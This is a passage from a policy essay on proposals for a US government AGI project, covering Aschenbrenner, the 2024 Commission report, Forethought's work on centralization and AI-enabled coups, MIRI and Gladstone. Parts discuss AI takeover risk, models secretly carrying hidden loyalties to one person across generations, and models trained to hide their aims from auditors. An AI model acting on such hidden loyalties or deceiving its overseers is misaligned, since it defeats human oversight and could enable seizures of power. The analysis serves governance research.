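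Patel objected that Microsoft's chief executive could already order engineers to find flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replied that the authorities would shut them down. But a government that can do that is restraining a company without owning it. Perhaps superintelligence changes this, as Aschenbrenner would no doubt say, but his point about automation also applies to governments. A president with a superintelligence might not need the generals and officials whose refusal Aschenbrenner counts on.

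Aschenbrenner also doubts that competing labs would slow down when they should, or that regulators could act quickly enough to make them. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous, just as reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. Someone with authority over every lab could make that decision for all of them at once, so this argument supports government command of the labs, at least in an emergency. But that person might not choose caution. Aschenbrenner admits that he is not confident in the government's competence, and the head of a project that exists to win a race would find a three-month delay very hard to defend.

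He therefore predicts that the government's project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He expects the government to act late and then suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when within weeks it went from playing down Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income on it. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. A frightening AI demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs might be enough to trigger a similar effort for AI.

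Aschenbrenner doesn't rule out the government buying the labs outright, but he thinks it more likely that they would work under defense contracts or in a joint venture in which the cloud companies and labs merge their efforts "more-or-less 'voluntarily'". The state would direct the work, but the companies would keep their owners. He points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so by that standard his project would leave an unusual amount in private hands. Companies could also pursue civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

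He gives some thought to oversight. Congress would have to vote for the money, which he puts in the trillions. To avoid the Manhattan Project's secrecy toward Congress, he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. Senators could then question them before they started work, but confirmation by itself wouldn't let senators see what the project was doing a year later, when the hardest decisions might come.

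Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Yet in the same chapter he calls the project the only sane option and argues that, since it is inevitable, starting early would be better. The prediction and the recommendation need to be judged separately, because the government could take charge of AI, as he predicts, and make things worse.

So far, little evidence supports the prediction. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a tally from May 2026, Dubach found that most of the technical forecasts examined had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no president had used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The Wire China described the Trump administration as more skeptical of AGI than its predecessor and more interested in keeping American AI technology dominant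 around the world. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still up to two years away.

### The Commission's recommendation of November 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, took up the idea five months after Aschenbrenner's essays. All 12 members approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which they submitted on November 19. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

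The goal is not very clear. The Commission defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in all areas of thinking and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected the same day that a system merely as good as people does not surpass the best of them. The Commission's *Recommendations* page has "usurp" instead of "surpass". A program with a budget and a deadline would need a definition clear enough to tell when it had succeeded.

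The Commission asks Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and money to pay for them, though it names no sum. It also wants the secretary of defense to give items that AI developers need a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that ranks defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so the project could get chips and electrical equipment ahead of other buyers.

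The contracts might matter more than the priority rating, because a president can classify research that the government pays for. Congress could therefore make much new AI work eligible for classification by funding it, a consequence the Commission does not discuss.

The recommendation invokes the Manhattan Project but contains little about secrecy and nothing about protecting weights, vetting researchers or keeping control of the AGI once it exists. Only one recommendation in the accompanying chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), mentions espionage. It is that Congress should bar Chinese investors from board seats and inside information at American companies in strategic technologies.

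In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said he expected the project to consist of contracts with companies, as he said the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had. He added that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he answered that most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that there were risks "we're gonna have to confront". This answer explains which country he wants to build AGI first, but doesn't address whether either could control it.

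Aschenbrenner's argument makes the omission more serious. If China can take whatever the labs build, paying them to build faster mostly gives China better models to steal. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power for training by two years. But a lab can't buy security as quickly as it buys chips, so a two-year acceleration could leave the weights of a much more powerful model behind the same defenses.

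Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission, had told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely searched all 793 pages of the Commission's report for evidence of a race and found that it mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending that the United States build it. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan called for world leadership by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry was only a little above what market analysts already forecast for China. Lovely claimed only that the Commission had failed to show that China had an AGI program, not that no program existed.

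Kuiken argued, in effect, that the United States should not wait for proof. When Axios asked him about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model had startled Washington the month before, he said Americans should always expect to be surprised by China's progress and should not count on intelligence agencies to warn them in time. That is a fair argument for preparing but a weaker one for racing, because a strong Chinese company can be a serious competitor without its government having an AGI project.

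The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a different problem in a comment that Obsolete reprinted. If the United States got AGI a year before China, Gwern argued, other countries would know that it could be done and would have strong reasons to copy or steal it. To keep its lead, the United States would have to sabotage or bomb their programs or buy the countries off, and the Commission had not said which it would do. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would offer other countries a share in the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects, and would enforce the bargain if necessary. Enforcing it against China could mean war between nuclear powers.

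### Electricity or the bomb

In July 2024 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises, including the military importance of AI, but denied that they call for a government project. He argued that electricity, steel and computing also transformed industry, and that no modern army can fight without them, yet the United States never had a Manhattan Project for any of them. Governments buy these things from private suppliers and keep only the last stages of making a weapon secret. The science of jet engines and electricity is open to anyone, for example, but building a B-2 bomber requires its blueprints and engineers who know how to use them.

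Tabarrok thought AI would work the same way, because a model needs tools and information before it can do a particular job. In an example he took from Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems in a test of real software engineering, while Devin, a product that builds an agent around a model, solved between 14 and 23 percent. An army could therefore buy an ordinary model and keep secret whatever it had added, along with the plans and data it fed in, which armies have long experience of guarding.

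But the additions are often easier to build than the model. A small team of engineers can build good software around a model in a few months, and a rival state certainly could. A thief who took the weights would skip training, which is the hard stage. The comparison with electricity will also weaken as models need less built around them, because a model that can design a weapon or run a research program largely unaided is much closer to a finished military asset than electric current is.

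This reply shows that the weights need guarding, which Tabarrok's comparison would lead readers to underrate, but not that the government has to run the labs. The internet also began as a Pentagon project, and universities did most of the work in the open. The government controls an unusually large part of the supply chain for nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner would need to explain why AI has to follow that model when most military technology has not.

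### A forecast that may help itself come true

Gideon Futerman, who studies catastrophic risks, argued the same month that Aschenbrenner's predictions could help bring about a race. Officials become more likely to start one when a respected insider tells them that it is inevitable and that superintelligence is a matter of national survival. Political scientists call this securitization: someone declares a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and measures that would normally be unthinkable become acceptable. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity".

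His evidence came from a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who examined how the great powers had responded to ten possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that collective protection tended to fail when governments treated an issue mainly as a matter of national security. After 1945, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control of atomic energy, and each built a nuclear arsenal. Ten cases is a small sample, however, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Governments may treat an issue as a national contest because countries are already competing over it, whereas no country stood to gain a military advantage from the ozone hole.

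Futerman also used Aschenbrenner's first premise against him. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival that saw it coming would have a strong motive to attack before it was finished. That danger gives both sides some reason to agree not to build it, an option he accused Aschenbrenner of dismissing with hardly any argument. To the objection that there may not be time, he answered that governments had drawn up and negotiated the Baruch Plan, the American plan for international atomic control, in about a year, and that even a temporary pause in AI would gain time. But the Baruch Plan failed, and he cites it elsewhere as a case where national rivalry prevailed.

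Some safety advocates believed that Aschenbrenner's essay had influenced events. In the discussion under *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one reader wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner. The timing is consistent with that, but Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the project to his fellow commissioners himself, and he credits nobody else in the published interview. Officials in Washington were also already thinking in terms of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that idea to a wider group, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several think tanks, and reports that President Biden's senior staff brought every background conversation back to China. Aschenbrenner probably did more to make the idea of a government project respectable than to start the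 race.

Futerman thought governments could restrict the spread of model weights and improve the labs' cybersecurity through ordinary politics, with public debate and a weighing of costs. He agreed with Aschenbrenner about protecting weights but disagreed with him about almost everything that would follow.

### Soft nationalization

Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research organization, offered a rival forecast in 2024. It agreed that the government would take more control as AI became more important to national security, but thought a single project unlikely for practical reasons. The industry had attracted more than a trillion dollars of private funding, and several of the companies involved were worth over a trillion dollars each. Their AI labs were closely integrated with the rest of their business, so taking the labs away would set off a huge legal and political fight. Officials also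 tended to credit private competition for America's lead.

The organization expected "soft nationalization" instead, in which the government adds controls one at a time as events seem to demand. It sorted the possible measures into thirteen groups and gave precedents for many of them. Officials might place permanent inspectors in labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, or choose a company's executives, as the government did at the mortgage lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The government might also buy a controlling stake, as it did in General Motors in 2009. Other measures included clearances for researchers, permits for large training runs and classification of some research.

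Three invented scenarios illustrate how this might happen. In the first, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions, and Washington restricts where key people may travel and work. In the second, news of Chinese drone swarms in 2029 leads to security clearances, limits on sharing research abroad and government seats on the labs' boards. The government takes over a company completely only in the third, set in 2035, after a biotechnology start-up finds a way to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, and it takes over only that company.

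Critics thought the term "soft nationalization" covered too much. Research contracts and reporting rules are ordinary government business, and calling them nationalization of any kind may put off people who would otherwise support them. Convergence Analysis conceded that the term fitted some of its measures badly. Its forecast is also closer to Aschenbrenner's than it looks, since he did not expect the state to own the labs either. The two forecasts differ on whether the labs will merge and whether the government will take charge all at once.

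Events so far have favored Convergence Analysis on that question. The voluntary testing that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is a single, fairly light measure, and the labs remain separate competitors. A sudden crisis could still prove Aschenbrenner right. But gradual control has a disadvantage that Hammond's and Aschenbrenner's plans would at least partly avoid. Congress could vote on a single project's budget and question its officials. Agencies that add a clearance rule one year and a board seat the next could gain much the same control without Congress ever voting on it.

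## Safety advocates divide over a single government project, 2024 to 2025

Aschenbrenner and the Commission wanted a government project chiefly to beat China. Safety advocates could want one because a single American developer, with no domestic rival, could more easily stop and check a dangerous model, and there would be only one set of weights to guard. Several plans for governing AI relied on this idea, but Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought nobody had examined it closely enough.

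Hadshar and Davidson compared one AGI project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organization that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. The comparison covered racing, concentration of power and information security. They defined centralization as merging the existing AGI efforts or shutting down all but the leader, either of which would require heavy government involvement. "Western" meant American in practice, since they saw no plausible developer of AGI outside the United States and China. They called the note rough, and their firmest conclusion was that nobody should feel very confident that centralizing would be good.

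### Racing and concentration of power

Companies that compete to build AGI first have a reason to skimp on safety, and a merger would remove most of that pressure. Forethought expected the gain to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other, and regulators could slow down separate companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Rival labs look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

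The comparison is therefore between one project and several *well-regulated* ones, which favors having several projects. Federal testing of new models was still voluntary in mid-2026. Hadshar and Davidson listed the possibility that regulation would fail among the main ways they could be wrong.

The effect on the race with China was harder to judge. Pooling American AI chips would speed up development and could lengthen the US lead. The project could then use the extra time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be most valuable. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop once they were ahead.

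The note argues with much less hesitation that a merged project would concentrate power. The project would have more chips and researchers than any lab has now, and it would no longer have competitors watching it. Rival labs are unusually good at monitoring each other because they have the expertise to recognize misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Customers would also lose, because labs that compete for business sell their best models early and fairly cheaply, whereas a monopoly could keep its strongest models for itself and the government.

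Less obviously, a single project could also get closer attention from officials, whose time is limited. The president cannot work closely with half a dozen AI projects but could easily do so with one. That project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

A careful charter could reduce these dangers, for example by requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubted that such rules would last. Competing labs share their models to avoid losing customers, but a monopoly would do so only while someone forced it to. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that explained what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its charter.

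### The odds of theft

Information security is, on its face, the best argument for a single project. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them than any single lab, and probably access to the government's best protection. Forethought thought that, all else equal, a merger would make the weights harder to steal.

But a project that held all of America's best AI would be a far more valuable target than any one lab, so foreign intelligence services would probably attack it differently, perhaps with more people and before its defenses were ready. On RAND's scale, a top-priority state operation may cost a hundred times as much as a standard one, so a merger that made the project a top-priority target could easily cancel out the benefit of better security.

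A merger also would not necessarily reduce the number of people who could betray the secrets. Some weak points increase with the number of organizations, but others, such as employees and buildings, increase with total size. If the project kept every lab's staff, a foreign intelligence service could approach as many potential informers as before. The government could also provide strong security to several separate labs, or require it of them.

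In the online discussion of the note, one commenter rejected that last point. He argued that several labs would never be as secure as one, because together they are only as secure as the weakest, and because more projects mean more people who might leak secrets or spy. His first argument is strong whenever the labs' models are about equally good, since a thief then needs to steal from only one lab.

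If each of three labs had a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance that all three would get through the year safely would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. That leaves a 49 percent chance of at least one theft. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any lab's real security.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of theft at each | Chance of at least one theft |
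|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 20% | 49% |
| One project, no easier or harder to rob than a lab | 20% | 20% |
| One project that draws much heavier attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Three labs with better security | 7% | 20% |
| Two labs with better security and a careless third | 7%, 7% and 50% | 57% |

On these assumptions, the single project is safer unless the merger raises its yearly risk from 20 percent to more than 49 percent. That wide margin favors the commenter's position. Without a merger, the government would have to cut the risk at all three labs by about two-thirds, to 7 percent each, to match a single project at 20 percent. One careless company would keep the combined risk above that level.

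The independence assumption probably overstates the risk of theft from the three labs. The same foreign services attack all of them, and the labs buy similar chips and software, so a flaw that lets a thief into one may let the thief into the others. In the extreme case, where the labs are always robbed together or not at all, the chance of a theft is 20 percent, the same as for the single project. The calculation also doesn't account for what is stolen. Someone who robs one of three labs may get only the second-best model, while someone who robs the single project gets the best one and perhaps every lab's training methods.

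Forethought concluded that the net effect of a merger was unclear, but thought it more likely to keep the weights from less capable thieves than from China. China has the resources for a difficult theft and would want the merged project's weights more than anyone. Another commenter objected that stronger defenses would make the weights harder for China to steal too. That is true, but a merger would also make them more valuable to China. If Forethought is right, centralization does more for safety advocates who fear that terrorists will get dangerous models than for the China hawks who called loudest for it.

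### The verdict and the replies

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that centralization would probably do more harm than good, because a small group with unchecked control of the most powerful AI might seize power and keep it permanently. They thought the race with China would probably intensify, which would cancel most of the safety benefit, and that several labs could be secure enough with government help.

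This verdict depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control, as Forethought acknowledged. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent, which they knew was lower than many of their colleagues' estimates, and they had not modeled the trade-off. Commenters pressed them on this, since if an AI system takes over, it no longer matters how many people shared control of it beforehand.

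People who agree about everything else can still disagree about the merger because they estimate the risk of an AI takeover differently. Suppose the merger would reduce that risk by a tenth but add two percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship. It would be worth it to someone who puts the takeover risk at 50 percent, because it would remove five points of risk, but not to someone who puts it at 5 percent, because it would remove only half a point. This assumes that the merger would reduce the takeover risk, which Hadshar and Davidson doubted.

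One commenter argued that government centralization would slow AI down enormously, as it had slowed fusion research once a single reactor design had received most of the public money. He considered this the most important point in the whole debate. He did not accept the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so the project started a field rather than merging an existing one. Another reader suspected that fusion research had centralized because fusion was hard, and that centralization had not caused the difficulty. One of the note's authors answered that indiscriminate bureaucracy would also make the project less competent, including at safety. The Commission wanted a government project in order to develop AI faster, so a project that slowed AI down would defeat its purpose.

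Other readers thought the question was badly posed. One would have opposed a project at that time whatever its merits in theory, because he expected the incoming administration to choose a leader who would ignore the dangers. Another suggested that safety advocates stop asking which arrangement was better and prepare advice for a president who had already chosen one and wanted to know how to make it go well.

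That second suggestion is close to Forethought's own conclusion that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project might be limited to initial training and safety testing, and be required to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would finish and sell them. Separate labs might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

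One of the proposed safeguards would make model weights harder to secure. To keep a leading lab from getting too far ahead, the note suggests requiring it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Every sale would create another copy that someone could steal. The note also suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap access to its models, which would spread the benefits without sharing the weights.

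Hadshar and Davidson also disputed Aschenbrenner's claim that a single project is coming anyway. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. Antitrust law discourages monopolies, and a government that wants more influence over AI can get it through defense contracts.

### How a few people could seize power

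In April 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden explored the fear behind this verdict more fully in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. More than 200 coups succeeded around the world between 1950 and 2010, but they have been very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. The report examines what happens once AI can do all these people's jobs.

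The first danger is AI that openly obeys one person. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander in chief, and a company head could argue that ethical limits make AI engineers less productive. Neither would need to be planning a coup at the time. Both have legitimate authority, and in a crisis few people would want to delay a military system over a theoretical objection. If the designers never decided whether the robots should put the law or the leader first, the robots might later carry out an order that human soldiers would have refused.

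Once AI systems do most of a lab's research, its chief executive could also tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually to systems that the armed forces buy. The army might test these systems thoroughly and still miss a change made several generations earlier. At the time of the report, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to find. The idea that a hidden loyalty could survive a serious audit is an extrapolation, as Davidson and his colleagues more or less admit, because detection methods will improve too.

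Exclusive access is the danger most relevant to a debate about secrecy. As models become more dangerous, labs will have good reasons to restrict their use, but executives could exempt themselves by citing productivity, and senior officials by citing national security. A few people might then have far better tools for hacking, weapons design and political strategy than everyone else. They could break into the army's own robots, build a force of drones in automated factories, or use superhuman campaign advice and selective prosecutions to dismantle a democracy without violence. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo also gave concentration of power as a reason not to develop AGI in secret.

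All of this applies to company heads and heads of state alike, so the report gives little support to people who would simply leave the labs alone. Like Aschenbrenner, it says that a chief executive with a superintelligence could threaten the government. But if that executive is dangerous because nobody can check what the AI is doing, handing the AI to a government project only changes which small group people have to trust. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the usurper is the director of a government project, who secretly makes the military's AI loyal to himself because he doesn't trust the Pentagon with it.

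Forethought argues that a single project would make each of these dangers worse. No outsider would know enough to audit it, and the AI systems that helped with an internal audit might themselves be disloyal. Models from different labs could not monitor one another. The government would depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or a security flaw in its models would affect every agency at once.

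The proposed safeguards begin with rules, which labs would put into their contracts with governments and into the documents that set out how a model should behave:

- AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around a lab's security.
- No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.
- The armed forces should use AI from several independent developers.
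- Government AI should not serve the interests of a party or a politician.

To enforce the rules, auditors would examine a model's internal workings, training data and training code. Different teams would control different stages of development. The lab would also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, so that later tampering would be detectable.

This problem differs from the theft that RAND studied. Forethought also wants protection against the chief executive, who does not need to steal the weights but might alter them or use a version without safeguards. Secure buildings and clearances do little to prevent that, since the most senior people approve everyone else's access.

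The last group of safeguards spreads knowledge and access. Employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties should know what the best models can do, and many of them should be able to use the same strategic advice as the president. The report makes exceptions for two capabilities. Few people should have access to weapons design, and several government bodies should oversee it. Defenders of critical systems should get hacking capabilities first. The report advises against centralization unless other risks make it necessary. If centralization does happen, the report recommends a partnership with companies over nationalization, with oversight by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries.

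Davidson and his colleagues concede that a leader bent on taking power could remove many of these protections. But they argue that one side of a contract cannot rewrite it alone, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems plausible, though the report has no evidence from AI to support it and could hardly have any yet.

A commenter on the report pointed out that the risks of a coup and an AI takeover are linked. Plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily ask other people to check its work, which would make it much easier for a disloyal AI to take power for itself. If so, measures against coups also protect somewhat against takeover, and the bargain in the second illustration is less favorable to a merger than it looked.

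### MIRI's objection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, considers human extinction the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda from May 2025, Barnett and Scher compared the risks of four possible futures and judged a single project too dangerous to attempt. People who think AI takeover is a greater risk than concentration of power might have expected MIRI to favor such a project.

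| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgments, but they show where MIRI disagrees with other supporters of a project. Barnett and Scher rated a national project better than private labs only on misuse, because one well-guarded developer is less likely to let dangerous models spread. They rated it no better on loss of control because they had in mind a project that races to build superintelligence by automating AI research, and they thought nobody knew how to do this safely, whoever was in charge.

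They listed seven ways in which such a project could fail:

1. The American lead proves too small.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project provokes a war.
4. Progress stalls for lack of computing power or new ideas.
5. The AI escapes human control.
6. Even a superintelligence fails to give the United States a decisive advantage.
7. Government of the project breaks down.

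The last item covers two opposite outcomes. Someone may use the AI to seize power, or officials may be so worried about abuse that they never use it. The project has to avoid all seven failures. The agenda gives no probabilities, but if the project had, again as an illustration, an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, its chance of avoiding them all would be slightly less than half.

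Barnett and Scher nevertheless saw some benefits in a single government project. The government would have fewer developers to stop if it decided to halt AI development. The project's leaders could also redirect it to designing the technology needed to enforce a worldwide halt, but they would have to recognize the project's danger in time and give up what they had been hired to build. The agenda leaves open how to give them an incentive to do that, and the history of large weapons programs gives little reason to expect that they would.

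MIRI prefers to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. This would still concentrate power, because governments would need tight control over AI chips to enforce a long halt. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that such control carries a major risk of authoritarian rule. They also say that protecting weights and algorithmic secrets would help both a national project and a halt, which makes security one of the few things on which MIRI, Forethought and Aschenbrenner could agree in practice.

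### A hawkish case against a Manhattan Project

Opposition to a government project extended beyond safety researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) also rejected one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They were concerned about competition with China and wanted more American chip factories, more military drones and tighter export controls.

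Hendrycks and his coauthors imagined the Commission's proposal as a desert compound, staffed by top researchers and filled with chips that the government had commandeered. They argued that satellites would easily spot it and missiles could destroy it. Putting the data centers underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Rival powers would sabotage the project rather than let the United States dominate them or lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors called this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought that governments should preserve it.

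Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier. They built on Futerman's argument against Aschenbrenner that a rival would have a motive to attack before a superintelligence was finished. If China could spy on an American project, it could copy the results and keep pace. If it couldn't, it might attack the data centers, perhaps in a limited strike that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war. Better security would therefore reduce the risk of theft but raise the risk of attack. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it believed the other would, and they recommend an agreement that both sides can verify. The argument works only against people who expect superintelligence to bring a sudden and overwhelming advantage. If the advantage came gradually, China would have less reason to attack, but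 the United States would also have less reason to race.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with nearly everyone else who wanted to protect weights about how much security to seek. They called security that could withstand a superpower "implausible" and advised against pursuing it. Instead, they said, labs should aim to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might release a model on principle. They considered a public release of weights potentially far worse than a theft by China, because nobody can recall a published model, and terrorists are much more likely than a government to use one to make a biological weapon.

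Their other reason was the loss of researchers. They wrote that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would send skilled people abroad, possibly to China, the country the policy was meant to keep behind.

Their plan gave the government a correspondingly modest role. The government would share intelligence about foreign hackers, change employment law so that labs could vet applicants more thoroughly, and require companies to undergo simulated attacks and test their models. They put nationalization at the extreme end of a scale of government control, and defense against the top-priority operations of the most capable states at the extreme end of a scale of security. They recommended the middle of both scales.

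A plan that relies on sabotage is hard to reconcile with strong lab security. Barnett and Scher observed that labs would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch their progress and interfere with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if labs became too secure for hacking and other sabotage to work, deterrence could come to rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

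This is a problem for SL5, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because stealing a model and disrupting its training are different operations. A lab can make its weights extremely hard to copy and still depend on power plants and cooling equipment that a rival could disable. The rival would find it harder to see how far the lab had got, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves propose inspections that could show a lab's progress without revealing its secrets.

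## Plans of 2025 for government control with checks built in

By the spring of 2025, critics had warned supporters of a government AGI project that spies could steal from it, rivals could bomb it and its own leaders could use it to seize power. Some supporters responded by designing checks. Their plans range from a single merged project under the Energy Department to federal examiners working inside companies that stay private. The checks are generally more credible in the plans that give the state less control.

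### Gladstone's evidence that China is inside the labs

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. They had spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, lab researchers, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. Most of the people they quote are anonymous. The Harrises also blacked out many passages and offer private briefings on some of them.

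They claim that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. The public evidence, given in a footnote, is that Chinese hackers sent phishing messages to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and another hacking group obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive data on its cloud servers. China clearly wants what these companies have and sometimes gets it, but none of these cases involved the theft of model weights.

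The rest of the evidence is testimony. A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience judged that all the labs were severely penetrated. A former senior intelligence official described secret cases in which unpublished Google research had ended up with university students in China. Lab insiders had told Gladstone during an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher knew of two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out unnoticed. He said the flaws stayed open for months after staff had reported them, though this doesn't prove that anyone used them to steal weights.

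This makes it likely that China has sources in some of the labs, but an outsider cannot verify "every" or "almost certainly". The intelligence veterans may know more than they could say, or careers spent hunting spies may have made them quick to assume spies are present. Chinese progress is not good evidence of theft either. The Harrises themselves credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with three simple techniques that made training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published all three.

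Their finding about sabotage is better supported. In November 2024 they toured an AI data center with former special forces operators, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The data center's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Such an attack could also lead to theft, because a project in a race might move its weights to a less secure building to keep working.

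The Harrises conclude that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures its labs. They therefore argue that a project should first delay China's work and protect American research, and only then speed up its own research. The Commission's 2024 recommendation set no such order of priorities.

The Harrises think ordinary government clearances are too slow and miss too much. They would have private firms do the background checks, and an executive order would allow labs to hire and fire based on the results. This plan undercuts Aschenbrenner's claim that only the state can vet a lab's staff. Researchers' foreign ties would complicate the vetting. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at the leading labs were born abroad. The Harrises say that China pressures people, including some American citizens of Chinese descent, through relatives who live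 there, and they want vetting to cover where an applicant's family lives. They acknowledge that measures against spies among the staff will face constitutional obstacles.

### Who would command the project

*America's Superintelligence Project* puts the Energy Department in charge but limits its role to general supervision and close oversight of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Most of the energy and defense specialists the Harrises consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research day to day. The labs would run it in a public-private partnership. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models and share the profits from any that the project could safely sell. This is government direction on the scale of five degrees of state control, although the companies would keep their shareholders.

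The Harrises share Forethought's fear of AI-enabled coups, and they point out that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project might gain more power than any leader in history. They propose several checks:

- Several people must independently approve major decisions.
- Nobody may use a highly persuasive model alone.
- Overseers talk to the technical researchers directly and constantly.
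- Researchers have a duty to report problems, and the law protects them when they do.
- Work can stop if there is evidence of a serious security breach, of an AI that nobody can control, or of failing oversight.

Giving officials direct access to researchers may be the most useful of these, and it doesn't require a merger. Dozens of people in the labs and in government complained to the Harrises that companies filter what officials hear through their policy teams.

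The Harrises also look to the nuclear chain of command. Nuclear specialists told them that the president doesn't make every launch decision, and that in some circumstances a base commander may act, subject to further checks. An AI project could likewise let a few people make narrow, urgent decisions and refer other decisions to someone voters can hold responsible. It could also use codes and keys.

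The Harrises recognize that the comparison with nuclear weapons has a limit. An officer with a nuclear weapon can choose little more than where to aim and whether to fire, whereas someone controlling a superintelligence can ask it for anything. Two officers can check a launch order against a code, but two people reading a long plan by an AI much cleverer than they are might both approve it without understanding what it would do.

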